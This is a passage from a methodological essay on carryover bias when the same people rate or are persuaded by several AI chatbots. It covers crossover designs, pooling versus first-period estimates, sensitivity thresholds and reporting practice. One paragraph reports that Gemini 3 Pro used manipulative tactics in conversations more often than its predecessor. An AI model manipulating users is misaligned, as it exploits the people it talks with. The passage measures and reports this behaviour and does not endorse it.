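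Comparing each release with its own flashcard group can help account for participants becoming harder to persuade by any means, since both groups will change and the ratio may stay about the same. But if people have become warier of chatbots in particular, only the chatbot group will change, and the new model will look weaker than it would have a year earlier.

The ratio also depends on how persuasive the flashcards are. Akbulut and colleagues found that their health flashcards worked unusually well, which may partly explain why the chatbot seemed less effective on health than on finance or policy.

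One part of Google's testing avoids carryover. To measure how often a model attempts manipulation, Google had it talk with another chatbot playing a user, which can start every conversation with no memory of earlier models. In these tests and in the logs of conversations with people, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google found no sign that this made it more effective. Akbulut and colleagues also found that more frequent manipulation did not consistently produce more persuasion, so simulated users can't replace the human study.

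A test of one version may later support decisions about others. Google DeepMind (2026) relied on safety evaluations of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash in its August model card for the Gemini 3.5 Audio models, because it judged that the audio models had no meaningful new capabilities relevant to severe risks. This seems reasonable for tools that translate and transcribe speech. But if a conversational model were assessed this way, an error in the original human study would carry through to every release that relied on it.

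### Can an old trial predict the effect of a new version?

Running a new human study for every model update is expensive. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) gives conditions under which data from one randomised trial can estimate or bound the effect of a later model that nobody in the trial used. The method is intended for tools that support decisions in high-risk fields.

As a simplified example of how such limits can arise, suppose doctors in a trial used a model that recommended one of two treatments, and an updated model would make the same recommendation for 80% of the patients. If 70% of those patients recovered in the trial, the same recoveries, equal to 56% of all patients, should occur under the new model. The new model would recommend the other treatment for the remaining 20%, and the trial may contain no information about how they would respond. Anywhere from none to all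 of them might recover, so the overall recovery rate under the new model lies between 56% and 76%.

The example relies on doctors responding to the same recommendation in the same way, whichever model it comes from. They might not if they trust the new model less. Chen and Oberst's assumptions allow for this by treating a model's effect as dependent on users' trust in it. Many models are also deterministic, meaning that they always give the same output for the same case. A trial of one deterministic model therefore can't show what would have happened to a particular kind of patient if the model had recommended the other treatment. Because of this, Chen and Oberst recommend ways to design the first trial to reveal as much as possible about future versions.

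This approach works poorly for conversations. Two versions of a chatbot will almost never produce the same conversation, and even one version can answer the same message differently. If the share of matching cases falls from 80% to zero, the limits in the example widen to between 0% and 100%, so we can learn nothing from them about the update.

Researchers could instead match conversations on a few features. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the number of checkable claims accounted for most of the variation in persuasive impact between conditions. A developer might predict a new version's effect from how many such claims it makes. But the developer would have to assume that the update changed nothing else that matters, such as how warm or flattering the chatbot is, and that people who had used the old version would trust the new one to the same degree. Researchers could check these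 assumptions only by asking people to talk with the new version.

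## Is the gain in precision worth the bias?

Carryover can bias a within-subject comparison, but a between-subject comparison can also be far off, because chance may put more of the generous raters in one group. Which design is more accurate depends on the size of the carryover gap and the number of participants.

### Why measuring people twice reduces noise

Suppose that in the plan with 200 people, ratings of the same chatbot have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the 7-point scale. If each person rated only one chatbot, the difference between the two groups' averages would have a standard error of about 0.21, and a true difference of 0.5 could easily show up as 0.1 or 0.9. If everyone rated both chatbots and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.5 across people, the standard error would be about 0.11, and the estimated difference would usually fall between 0.3 and 0.7.

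Pooling both periods improves precision because it doubles the number of ratings and compares people with themselves. If the correlation between a person's ratings in the two periods is ρ and ratings vary equally in both, pooling reduces the variance of the estimated difference between systems to (1 − ρ)/2 of what the first period alone would give.

Correlations in real studies are often lower than 0.5. Liu and Zhang calculated a close equivalent for 30 outcomes from published studies and found a median of 0.27, ranging from about zero to 0.93. At the median, pooling would cut the standard error by about 40%, the same reduction as recruiting 2.7 times as many people.

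### A second measurement or a second chatbot?

A pre-post design also measures people twice, but with only one chat in between. The first answer shows who already agreed, and adjusting for it multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two answers. If ρ is 0.8, the standard error falls by 40%.

Answering a question before the chat may make people reluctant to change their answer, or help them guess what the study is about. But everyone answers the same question, and nobody has already used another chatbot. A full within-subject design has both of those problems as well as any carryover from the first chatbot, so evidence that asking a question beforehand does little harm isn't enough to show that this design is safe.

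The 2021 paper that 83 articles cited to justify repeated measurement uses one name for both designs. Liu and Zhang found that 14 of the 33 articles counted as within-subject had given everyone the same first condition or no first condition. Those studies avoid unequal carryover between two orders, but other studies that cited the paper for the same purpose do not.

### What the survey experiments found

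In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared designs across six experiments. Repeated measurement tended to give the same results as asking once, with much greater precision. They encouraged political scientists to adopt repeated measurement.

*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports a much larger test. Jordan and colleagues point out that only one of the original six experiments was within-subject, and that it used about 900 students. Their study had 13,163 American adults from AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits people at random, and from the online platforms Prolific and Lucid. Everyone took part in six short experiments. For each person, the researchers randomly chose two experiments to measure once and four to measure twice.

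Repeated measurement reduced the estimated effect in 16 of the 18 combinations of experiment and sample. The median reduction was 20.1%. Combining all 18 results gave an average reduction of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 28.5%. Most individual differences were not statistically significant, which may explain why a smaller study missed the pattern. For samples of equal size, the standard error fell by a median of 49.4%.

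Three of the experiments were fully within-subject, meaning each person answered both versions of a question. The table shows how much this changed the estimated difference between the versions.

| Versions compared | AmeriSpeak | Prolific | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on "assistance to the poor" or "welfare" | −21.3% | −33.1% | −20.0% |
| Affirmative action for women or for racial minorities | −17.3% | −43.2% | −15.0% |
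| An opioid clinic two miles away or a quarter of a mile away | −10.8% | +76.5% | +7.6% |

On Prolific, distance from the clinic changed support by 7.1 points out of 100 when people saw one version and by 12.6 points when they saw both. The AmeriSpeak sample showed no such increase. Perhaps people care more about a quarter of a mile when they can compare it with two miles, but that doesn't explain why the samples differed. Chance may have contributed, since a result with p = 0.004 is less surprising among 18 comparisons.

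The average reduction across the nine within-subject results is 14.9% and not statistically significant, but excluding this one result raises it to 22.7% and makes it significant. The evidence that within-subject designs consistently shrink effects is therefore weaker than the overall average suggests.

The *American Political Science Review* published a revised version in 2026 under the title *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*. It again reports consistently smaller effects and still recommends repeated measurement for many practical uses.

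### When repeated questions make effects larger

McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, found effects in the opposite direction. In two experiments with about 2,000 people each, some participants read one argument and gave their opinion once. Others gave their opinion first, then read two arguments in random order and answered the same question again after each.

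| Argument | Shift when asked once | Shift when asked repeatedly | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. should be a state because its residents pay federal taxes | 5.6 points | 9.5 points | 0.31 |
| Washington, D.C. should not be a state because its officials have been corrupt | 2.2 points | 9.2 points | 0.07 |
| Negotiating drug prices could limit access to new drugs | 23 points | 51 points | < 0.01 |

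The last difference would change how a politician interpreted the result. After hearing the argument about access, 72% of people asked once still supported negotiations, compared with 42% of those asked repeatedly.

McDonald and Hanmer suggest that asking the same question again invites people to revise their answer. Some people may assume a survey wouldn't ask for the same information twice and so report what they think of the new argument instead of the policy.

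A difference in study design may explain much of the conflict between McDonald and Hanmer's results and those of Jordan and colleagues. Jordan and colleagues' pre-post experiments had a comparison group that also answered twice, so any general effect of being asked again largely cancelled out. McDonald and Hanmer compared people's later answers with their own first answers, and everyone in their repeated design read an argument before answering again. They also asked the questions close together. A chatbot study that reports only the before-to-after change also lacks a comparison group to cancel out the effect of being asked again.

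Inviting people to revise their answers could also hide a difference between two persuaders. Among people asked once, the tax argument moved opinions 3.4 points further than the corruption argument did. Among those asked repeatedly, the difference was 0.3 points. Both figures are too imprecise to rely on, but if people asked repeatedly change their answers after any reasonable argument, a strong and a weak chatbot could seem about equally persuasive.

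### When is the pooled estimate more accurate?

Mean squared error measures accuracy by adding the square of the bias to the variance. Since pooling passes on half of the carryover gap δ, the pooled estimate is more accurate on average when

(δ/2)² + (pooled standard error)² < (first-period standard error)².

Liu and Zhang analysed an experiment on "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" in which 453 people answered on a three-point scale. The standard errors were 0.033 for the pooled estimate and 0.070 for the first-period estimate. Pooling is the better choice if δ is below about 0.12 in either direction. With ten times as many people, both standard errors would shrink by a factor of about three but the carryover would not, so the limit would fall to about 0.04.

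Suppose pooling reduced the first-period effect of 0.289 by 20%, Jordan and colleagues' average. The carryover gap would have to be 40% of the effect, or about 0.116. The next table gives the typical error of each estimate (the square root of its mean squared error).

| Estimate | 453 people | 4,530 people |
|---|---|---|
| First period only | 0.070 | 0.022 |
| Pooled, with no carryover gap | 0.033 | 0.010 |
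| Pooled, with a gap of 0.116 | 0.067 | 0.059 |

At the original size, the pooled estimate and the estimate from the first period alone are almost equally accurate. In the larger study, the pooled estimate's typical error is more than twice as large as the other's.

Even when pooling is slightly more accurate, it can make the result look more certain than it is. If the gap is 0.116, the pooled estimate's 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect less than 60% of the time with 453 people, and almost never with 4,530.

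As a rough rule, pooling is more accurate if the carryover gap is smaller than 1.4 to 2 times the first-period standard error. The higher limit applies when people's two ratings are strongly correlated. For the 200-person trust study above, the limit is about 0.37 points. The bored participants in the earlier example had a carryover gap of 0.4, so using only their first ratings would have been slightly more accurate.

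Jordan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulation. They assumed a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and that repeated measurement would shrink the estimated effect by 20% and halve the standard error. With about 400 people, repeated measurement detected the effect 89% of the time, compared with 52% for asking once, and its average error was a third smaller. With about 1,600 people, both methods nearly always detected the effect, and their average errors were almost identical.

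The simulation assumes that repeated measurement shrinks an effect by a fixed percentage, so there is no bias when two conditions are equally effective. Carryover between chatbots may not work this way. In the earlier example, pooling favoured a careless chatbot over a careful one, even though newcomers trusted both equally. Jordan and colleagues chose experiments with large known effects, so their results provide little evidence on whether repeated measurement can create a difference where none exists. If it can, greater precision would make the false difference more likely to reach statistical significance.

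### Should researchers use within-subject designs?

Ho and Min advise against counterbalanced within-subject designs for estimating average effects, because randomizing the order doesn't guarantee the conditions that make the second period valid. McDonald and Hanmer give similar advice to researchers who want an accurate estimate of a single argument's effect, though they think repeated questioning can help a pilot study sort strong arguments from weak ones.

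Jordan and colleagues recommend repeated measurement as the default. They make exceptions for especially sensitive topics, and for studies that need the exact size of a large effect and have enough participants to estimate it without measuring people twice. Liu and Zhang also endorse within-subject designs if researchers explain why the carryover gap should be small and report how large a gap would overturn their conclusion.

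Some of this disagreement comes from different aims. Jordan and colleagues argue that survey researchers usually want to know whether a treatment has an effect and in which direction, and rarely care about its exact size. For that purpose, halving the standard error is worth losing a fifth of the effect. The tradeoff is worse for a developer that wants to know whether a new model is 10% or 30% more persuasive than the last one. When two models are close, even the estimated direction may be unreliable.

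List argues for choosing between within-subject and between-subject designs case by case, and groups within-subject designs by how plausible their assumptions are. In "overt" designs, it is hard to believe that the first treatment's effect has worn off. In "epochal" designs, it is hard to believe that nothing else changed over time. Both assumptions are more plausible in "stealth" designs, which List would always choose over a between-subject study. Asking people to rate two chatbots in a row seems to fit the overt category, while testing successive releases on the same panel seems to fit the epochal one.

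List also points out that, besides improving precision, a valid within-subject study can show how the effect varies from person to person, whereas a between-subject study compares group averages. For example, a within-subject study could reveal that people slightly prefer model B on average, but that a large minority trust it much less than model A. Carryover can distort these individual results too, because part of the difference between a person's ratings may come from the order in which they used the models.

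As a practical compromise, Liu and Zhang suggest collecting data in the second period even when its value is uncertain. The second measurement often takes little extra effort, and researchers can still analyze the first period alone. This works well when the second measurement is one more survey question, but a second conversation may take as long as the first.

### The cost of a second conversation

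With enough money for 400 ten-minute chats, a team could give 200 people two chats each or 400 people one each. In the trust example, the standard error would be about 0.11 with two chats each and 0.15 with one. The within-subject plan therefore reduces the standard error by only 29%, rather than 50%. At Liu and Zhang's median correlation of 0.27, the reduction would be about 15%. The within-subject plan also requires half as many people, which matters most when suitable participants are scarce.

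For persuasion, a within-subject design may have no precision advantage over a pre-post design. Repeated measurement cut the standard error by a median of 41% in Jordan and colleagues' pre-post experiments and 58% in their within-subject experiments, but each within-subject participant received two conditions. A pre-post design with twice as many participants, each receiving one condition, would also cut the standard error by about 58%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments asked different questions, but it suggests that asking participants a brief question before the chat could provide most of the precision researchers want from having them use a second chatbot.

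Trust is harder to measure before people use a system, since they can't say how much they trust a chatbot they have never used. Researchers can ask about trust in AI generally, but the answer will probably predict ratings of a particular model less well. The case for a within-subject design is therefore stronger for trust than for persuasion, even though contrast between systems makes carryover in trust harder to predict.

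### Do the survey results apply to long conversations?

Researchers can calculate the gain in precision for any outcome once they know its correlation and variance. The 20% reduction is much harder to generalize. Most of Jordan and colleagues' participants finished all six experiments in 5 to 10 minutes, and the three within-subject experiments changed only a few words in a question. None involved a conversation or a rating of trust in a system.

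A conversation probably causes more carryover than a change of wording, given Coppock's evidence that new information has more lasting effects. If researchers measured both chatbots' effects from people's original attitudes, and 90% of the first effect remained at the second measurement, the pooled difference between the two models would be 45% too small. Measuring attitudes again just before the second chat could remove most of that error.

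People may also remember their earlier answers better after defending them in a chat. In Jordan and colleagues' pre-post experiments, repeated measurement reduced effects by 54% among people who correctly reported whether their answer had changed, and by 2% among the rest. This fits the idea that people who remember their first answer try to stay consistent with it. Jordan and colleagues warn that the pattern could be an artefact, because the treatment affected who reported correctly.

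Putting more material between the two measurements did not help. Each additional survey item was associated with a reduction of 1.2% to 1.4% of the average effect. Jordan and colleagues consider this negligible, though over ten items it would add up to 12% to 14%. The extra material often included other repeated experiments, from which people may have learned what to expect. A chatbot study that adds questionnaires between conversations could have the same problem.

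The evidence on pre-post designs should transfer to studies of AI systems better than the evidence on within-subject designs, because the added step is still a short question. If asking that question before the chat reduced every model's measured effect by a fifth, the differences between models would also shrink by a fifth, but their order and the ratios between their effects would stay the same.

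The number of conversations may matter more than the length of each one. If the ten-question quiz described earlier had stopped after two questions, Claude's average lead over human persuaders would have been only about 4% below its starting lead. Over all ten questions, it was about 40% below. Nobody in the quiz switched persuaders, but the decline suggests that a bias too small to matter in a study with two short chats could become serious in one with 18.

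## Can the data show whether carryover occurred?

A counterbalanced study of two systems can reveal a difference in carryover between the two orders, but not carryover that is equally large in both. The usual test for such a difference is much less precise than the comparison between the systems, so it will often miss a difference large enough to seriously distort the result.

### What the usual test compares

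The test subtracts the first-period contrast from the second-period contrast. In the earlier trust example, system B led by 6 points in the first period and 14 in the second, so the estimated gap is 8. Most researchers would run the test as a regression that predicts each rating from the system, the period and the interaction between them:

rating = β₀ + β₁(B) + β₂(period 2) + β₃(B × period 2)

"B" is 1 for a rating of system B and 0 for a rating of A, and "period 2" is 1 for a second rating and 0 for a first. In the example, β₀ is 60 (A's first-period average), β₁ is 6 (B's first-period lead), β₂ is −4 (the change in A's average between periods) and β₃ is 8. Liu and Zhang show that the interaction coefficient, β₃, always equals the second-period contrast minus the first, so testing whether it is zero is the same as testing for a carryover gap.

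A significant interaction doesn't prove that carryover occurred. Press coverage or a model update between the periods could also cause one, and so could chance. Ho and Min suggest comparing the two periods' estimates as a first check, but warn that matching estimates may only mean that two biases have cancelled out.

Researchers can also compare the groups just before the second period. Higgins (2016), in *Revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2.0)*, notes that an imbalance larger than the one at the start of the study may indicate carryover. In a persuasion study, researchers could ask for everyone's opinion again before the second chat. If people who started with the stronger model now agree more with its position, some of its effect has probably lasted. This check can detect leftover attitude change, but it would miss people who have kept their opinions and become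 suspicious of chatbots.

### Why the test misses important gaps

Another way to calculate the estimated gap is to add up each person's two ratings. In the trust example, people who used A first gave the two systems a total of 130 points on average, and people who used B first gave them 122, so the difference is again 8.

The carryover test adds each person's two ratings together, so differences in how generously people rate make it imprecise. The pooled estimate subtracts one rating from the other, which cancels out those differences. The more consistent people are across their two ratings, the more precise the pooled estimate and the less precise the carryover test.

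The next table shows the difference for the 200-person trust study, assuming as before that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a correlation of 0.5. The last column gives the smallest true value that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| What the study estimates | Standard error | Smallest detectable value |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between systems, pooled | 0.11 | 0.30 |
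| Difference between systems, first period only | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Carryover gap | 0.37 | 1.03 |

In the example with bored participants, a study of 200 people would detect the 0.4-point gap only about 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,300 people, whereas about 280 would be enough to detect the standalone effect of 0.5 using only the first period.

Liu and Zhang found a similar pattern in the experiment on "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". The smallest effect detectable with 80% power from first-period data was 0.20 points on the three-point scale. The smallest detectable carryover gap was 0.34 points, larger than the wording effect. The estimated gap was only 0.021 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.21 to 0.26.

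To show what the test can miss, Liu and Zhang created an artificial gap by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone who had seen the "welfare" wording first. The test still found no significant gap, even though the subtraction reduced the pooled effect from 0.278 to about 0.18.

They also prove that the carryover test has less power than a first-period test of the treatment effect when people's two answers are positively related and the carryover gap is no larger than the effect. The first condition held for 29 of the 30 published outcomes they examined. So if a researcher finds no significant gap, either the study was too small for the finding to mean much, or it was large enough to have relied on the first period alone.

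The condition on the size of the gap is less likely to hold for trust in AI. Liu and Zhang treat carryover as a weakened form of the first treatment's effect, which fits leftover persuasion well. But contrast between two chatbots can produce a gap larger than the difference between them, as it did in the trust example. The test would be more likely to detect a gap that large, though it would still be imprecise.

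Medical researchers seldom test for carryover. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* reviewed 36 trials and found that four had tested for it, none with a significant result. As the review points out, such tests often have low power, so those results are weak evidence that carryover was absent.

### Testing first and then choosing an estimate

In 1965, the statistician James Grizzle proposed using the carryover test to decide how to analyse a crossover trial. If the test result is not significant, the analyst pools both periods. If it is significant, the analyst uses only the first. This procedure seems to offer the precision of pooling when pooling is safe and an unbiased estimate otherwise.

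*A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy* reports significant carryover on a simple calculation test, so the researchers analysed only the first period for that outcome. They found no significant carryover on two other tests, locating numbers and crossing out letters, so they used the standard crossover analysis for both.

Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that this two-step procedure produces misleading confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect in 95% of studies. With this procedure, the percentage is lower even when there is no carryover gap, and it can fall much further when there is one.

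Even when there is no carryover gap, a problem arises because the test and the first-period estimate use the same data. Suppose the people who rate system B first happen to be unusually generous. B's first-period lead will be too large, and its second-period lead will look small by comparison. If the difference between the two leads is large enough, the test will falsely indicate a carryover gap, and the analyst will switch to the first-period estimate just when it is badly wrong.

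In the 200-person trust study with no true gap, the test would wrongly find one 5% of the time. In those cases, the first-period interval would contain the true effect only about 47% of the time. The pooled interval would keep its usual 95% coverage in the other cases, so overall coverage would be about 92.6%.

The larger problem is that when a gap does exist, the test usually misses it and the analyst pools the data anyway. If the trust study had the 0.4-point gap caused by boredom, coverage would fall to about 60%. Coverage would be lowest, at 47%, with a gap of about 0.6 points.

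Liu and Zhang obtained similar results with figures from the "welfare" experiment. Coverage was 92.4% with no gap and fell to 43.3% at a gap of 0.19 points. They repeated the calculation for 27 results from seven published papers. With no gap, coverage was always between 92.0% and 93.6%. Each result's lowest coverage across gap sizes ranged from 30% to 72%.

They also prove that, when there is no gap, the two-step interval's coverage falls below 95% in exactly the studies where pooling is more precise than using the first period alone. These studies have the most to gain from a within-subject design.

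Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, reports that the procedure was still in use more than 30 years after Freeman criticized it, and argues again that researchers should abandon it. Higgins advises people who review medical evidence to treat first-period results as at risk of bias, especially if the researchers chose them because of a carryover test. The bias comes from reporting the first-period comparison only when the two periods disagree, so researchers can avoid this bias by planning to report that comparison whatever the test finds.

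### Why a larger sample doesn't rescue pooling

Ignoring the test and always pooling avoids the problem of choosing between estimates, but it leaves any bias from carryover in place, whatever the sample size. In the example with bored participants, where the true value is 0.5, a typical 95% confidence interval would centre on 0.7. With 200 people, it would run from 0.49 to 0.91, which just includes the true value. With 2,000 people, it would run from 0.63 to 0.77, which excludes it.

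In one of Liu and Zhang's simulations, the true effect was 0.50 and the carryover gap was 0.30. With 800 people, the pooled interval contained the true effect in only 2.3% of the simulated studies.

The two-step procedure's coverage recovers in large samples because the test becomes powerful enough to detect the gap. Liu and Zhang simulated this using a gap of 0.119 points taken from one of Jordan and colleagues' experiments. As the sample grew, coverage fell to about 37% and then returned to 95%. With 2,879 people, the test rejected pooling more than 99% of the time, so the analyst almost always used the first period alone and the second added nothing to the precision of the estimate.

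### How large would the gap have to be?

Liu and Zhang instead recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how large the carryover gap would have to be to overturn a significant result. Pooling adds half the gap to the standalone effect, so if the pooled estimate is p and the gap is δ, the corrected estimate is p − δ/2. Its standard error, s, is the same as the pooled estimate's, because the analyst is subtracting a fixed amount.

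At the usual 5% level, a positive result stops being significant when the corrected estimate falls to 1.96 standard errors:

p − δ/2 = 1.96s

Solving for the gap gives δ = 2(p − 1.96s). Dividing by p expresses the gap as a multiple of the pooled estimate, and writing t for p/s gives Liu and Zhang's threshold:

δ* = 2(1 − 1.96/|t|)

The next table applies the formula to two invented results from a trust study with a 7-point scale and a standard error of 0.10.

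| Pooled difference | t | Threshold δ* | Gap that removes significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 points | 6 | 1.35 | 0.81 points |
| 0.25 points | 2.5 | 0.43 | 0.11 points |

If contrast moves both systems' second ratings away from the first by the same amount, that shift would have to be about 0.4 points per rating to overturn the larger result, but only about 0.05 points to overturn the smaller one. Researchers would struggle to rule out a shift of 0.05 points on a 7-point scale, so the smaller result depends heavily on the assumption of equal carryover.

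The threshold can never exceed 2, however precise the study is, because a gap twice the pooled estimate would account for the entire estimate and leave a standalone effect of zero. A larger gap would mean that the true difference runs the other way. With t = 6, the corrected result would be significant in the opposite direction once the gap passed 2.65 times the pooled estimate, or 1.59 points.

A gap casts doubt on the pooled estimate's significance only if it is in the same direction as the estimate. If it is in the opposite direction, the study has understated the difference, which leftover persuasion and transfer of trust both tend to cause.

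Liu and Zhang apply the analysis only to significant results, but the same arithmetic can show how easily carryover could hide a difference. A pooled difference of 0.10 points with a standard error of 0.10 would not be significant, but a gap of −0.19 points would raise the corrected estimate to 0.196, just enough for significance. This matters when a developer treats a nonsignificant difference as evidence that a new model is no more manipulative than the old one.

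### How large are the gaps in published studies?

To judge which gaps are plausible, Liu and Zhang reviewed the 33 within-subject papers that had cited Clifford and colleagues' 2021 study. Only eight had the structure and data needed to estimate the gap, and six of those had a significant pooled result. To these six, Liu and Zhang added the experiments by Clifford and colleagues and by Jordan and colleagues, for a total of eight papers with 25 significant comparisons.

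Across the eight papers, the estimated gap averaged 0.352 times the pooled estimate, ignoring its direction, and the threshold for overturning significance averaged 1.168. Averages for individual papers ranged from 0.07 to 0.70 for the gap and from 0.43 to 1.77 for the threshold.

In one paper, which averaged only 24 people per comparison, the estimated gap of 0.52 exceeded the threshold of 0.43. But a gap in this direction makes a pooled estimate too small, so correcting for it would have strengthened the result. The average gap was in the same direction in four other papers. In the remaining three, the largest average gap was 0.24, far below that paper's threshold of 1.27.

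This is reassuring for survey experiments like these, but not a good guide to studies of AI systems. None of the eight papers compared two chatbots. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, the only one of the 33 papers whose title mentions AI, couldn't provide an estimate because it gave everyone the same first condition. The estimated gaps are also imprecise, for the same reasons the carryover test is weak.

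Expressing the gap as a multiple of the pooled estimate can mislead when two systems are similar. Suppose newcomers trust two chatbots equally, and the pooled difference comes entirely from carryover. The gap is then always twice the pooled estimate, which exceeds any possible threshold. An average of 0.352 from studies with real effects can't rule this out. Researchers comparing similar models should therefore also state the threshold in points and explain why a gap of that size is unlikely.

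Passing this check supports the direction of a result but not its size. In the example with a pooled difference of 0.60 points, a gap of 0.50 would leave a standalone effect of 0.35. That effect would still be significant (t = 3.5), but the pooled difference would overstate it by about 70%. A team could accept that error if it only needs to know which chatbot people trust more.

### Why a more complex model doesn't solve the problem

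Many studies use a mixed-effects model with a random intercept for each participant, which accounts for some people giving higher ratings than others. The intercept doesn't remove carryover, because it shifts both of a person's ratings by the same amount, while carryover changes only the second. Liu and Zhang prove that when everyone provides both ratings, adding random intercepts to the regressions they study leaves the estimated difference between systems unchanged. In the trust example, the estimate would still be 10 points, although newcomers prefer B by only 6.

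Adding order as a covariate doesn't help either. People who used A first rated the two systems 65 on average, and people who used B first rated them 61. A regression on system, period and order would estimate an order effect of 4 points and still estimate B's lead at 10. The order term accounts for half of the 8-point gap, but the other half remains in the estimated difference between systems.

With two systems, an analyst cannot adjust the second ratings for which system each person used first, because everyone who used one system second used the other first. Ho and Min call this perfect collinearity.

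Including the interaction between system and period separates the first-period effect from the gap, but makes the estimate less precise. In the trust example, the coefficient for system would be 6, the correct standalone effect. That coefficient is the first-period estimate, with the same standard error as if there had been no second period. Simulations in *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* also found that a model with terms for both period and carryover had no more power than a simple test on the first period. Leaving out the carryover term biased the estimates when carryover existed.

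Liu and Zhang still recommend the interaction model because it provides both the first-period estimate, β₁, and the pooled estimate, β₁ + β₃/2 (6 + 4 = 10 in the example). Readers of a results table can easily mistake β₁ for the pooled estimate.

The model also gives the two orders equal weight even when they have different numbers of people. In one of Liu and Zhang's simulations, this equal weighting corrected an estimate of 0.37 to the true value of 0.50.

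Analysts should cluster standard errors by participant because two ratings from the same person are related. If they treated all 400 ratings in the trust study as independent, the standard error of the pooled difference would be 0.15 instead of 0.11, and they could miss a real difference between the systems. The standard error of the carryover gap would be 0.30 instead of 0.37, so the test for carryover would produce false positives too often. Clustering corrects both standard errors but doesn't remove the bias from carryover.

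### What researchers can report

Researchers can report the first-period estimate alongside the pooled one, and decide before seeing the data which is the main result. Hackenburg and colleagues' separate analysis of first sessions served a similar purpose. If the two estimates differ, the first-period estimate shows readers what the conclusion would be without earlier exposure within the study. A substantial carryover gap remains possible even when the estimates agree, if the first-period estimate is imprecise.

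Results by order are also useful, ideally in a table with the average rating of each system in each period. Readers can use those four averages to calculate the first-period difference, the pooled difference and the estimated gap. They couldn't calculate all three from a single average for each system. If the table includes a standard error for each average, they can also run the sensitivity analysis themselves.

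Public data should record the order each participant followed. Liu and Zhang couldn't estimate a carryover gap for 25 of the 33 papers. Fourteen of those papers gave everyone the same first condition or had no first condition. For the other 11, the most common reason was that the available data lacked something needed for the estimate, such as a record of the order.

Studies with more than two conditions can offer more evidence, because a person's current condition no longer determines the previous one. In Kadambi and colleagues' study of nine chatbot variants, analysts could check whether people trusted a variant more after an incompetent one than after a competent one. They could then run the same check for the variant two or three chats earlier.

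*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) presents formal tests of how long carryover lasts when a company randomly switches a feature on and off over time. The tests rely on a separate random assignment for each block of time, so they wouldn't apply directly to a study where people judge a list of chatbots in shuffled order.

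## Which study designs avoid or measure carryover?

The simplest way to avoid carryover between AI systems is to give each participant only one. This loses some precision, part of which can be recovered by asking for people's opinions beforehand. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used this design to compare six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers asked each of 4,088 Americans about policy proposals on one of 12 topics, had them talk once with one model, and then asked about the same proposals again. About three-quarters discussed their assigned topic with the model, and the rest talked about travel.

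The travel group shows how much answers shift when people just answer twice and use a chatbot in between. This control mattered because six of the topics were about how chatbots should behave, and any pleasant chat might have changed people's views on those.

Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how the six models affected people's opinions. But people rated their conversations with GPT-5 significantly lower than those with the other models on most of the questions about accuracy, enjoyment and how compelling the responses were. Each person had used only one of the six models, so contrast with another model in the study can't explain those ratings.

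The finding on opinions is less conclusive. The tests compared models within each topic, and only about 43 people discussed a given topic with a given model. Comparing two groups of that size reliably detects only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The models also weren't instructed to persuade, so a study of deliberate persuasion might find larger differences between models.

The main drawback of a between-subject design is that it needs more participants. If everyone had talked with all six models, about 680 people could have provided the same number of conversations. The design also can't remove the effects of chatbots people used before the study. Hewitt and colleagues asked about prior AI use and trust in chatbots before the conversation, so analysts can at least check whether the results differ between regular users and everyone else.

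### Making the first period the main result

Researchers who want each person to use two systems can preregister the first-period comparison as their main analysis, publicly committing to it before they see the data. This gives them a valid between-subject result whatever happens later, and the second period provides extra evidence.

The first period has to include enough people on its own. In the trust study with a 7-point scale, detecting a difference of 0.5 points would take about 280 people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05, which would raise the number to about 480.

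The pooled estimate can then be a secondary result. Liu and Zhang show that pooling improves precision unless second-period answers are unusually noisy or people's two answers are negatively related. If the two answers were unrelated, pooling would reduce precision only if the second period's variance were more than three times the first's.

To keep people from saving their highest ratings for the second system, researchers can say in the consent form that the study involves several tasks, without mentioning that people will compare chatbots.

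### Giving some people the same system twice

A study of two systems can have four sequences instead of two, so that some people use A twice and others use B twice. In the earlier trust example, B gained 4 points when people used it right after A, and A lost 4 when they used it right after B. Suppose people who use the same system twice rate it the same both times.

| Sequence | Period 1 | Period 2 |
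|---|---|---|
| A then A | 60 | 60 |
| A then B | 60 | 70 |
| B then A | 66 | 56 |
| B then B | 66 | 66 |

Starting with A instead of B adds 4 points to either system's second-period rating. B scores 70 after A but 66 after B, and A scores 60 after A but 56 after B. Press coverage, the rival explanation in the earlier example, would have given each system the same second-period rating whichever one people had used first.

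Second-period ratings still overstate B's lead among newcomers, which is 6 points. B leads by 10 points both among people who started with A (70 against 60) and among people who started with B (66 against 56). This is closer to the truth than the 14 points from a study with two sequences. It is still too high because only one group in each comparison has switched systems, so contrast affects only one of the two ratings.

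Comparing only the people who stayed with one system gives 66 − 60 = 6, which is correct in the example because repetition had no effect. Real users might trust a chatbot more the second time because they have learned how to get good answers from it, and they might learn more from one system than from the other. The comparison would then measure the effect of longer use.

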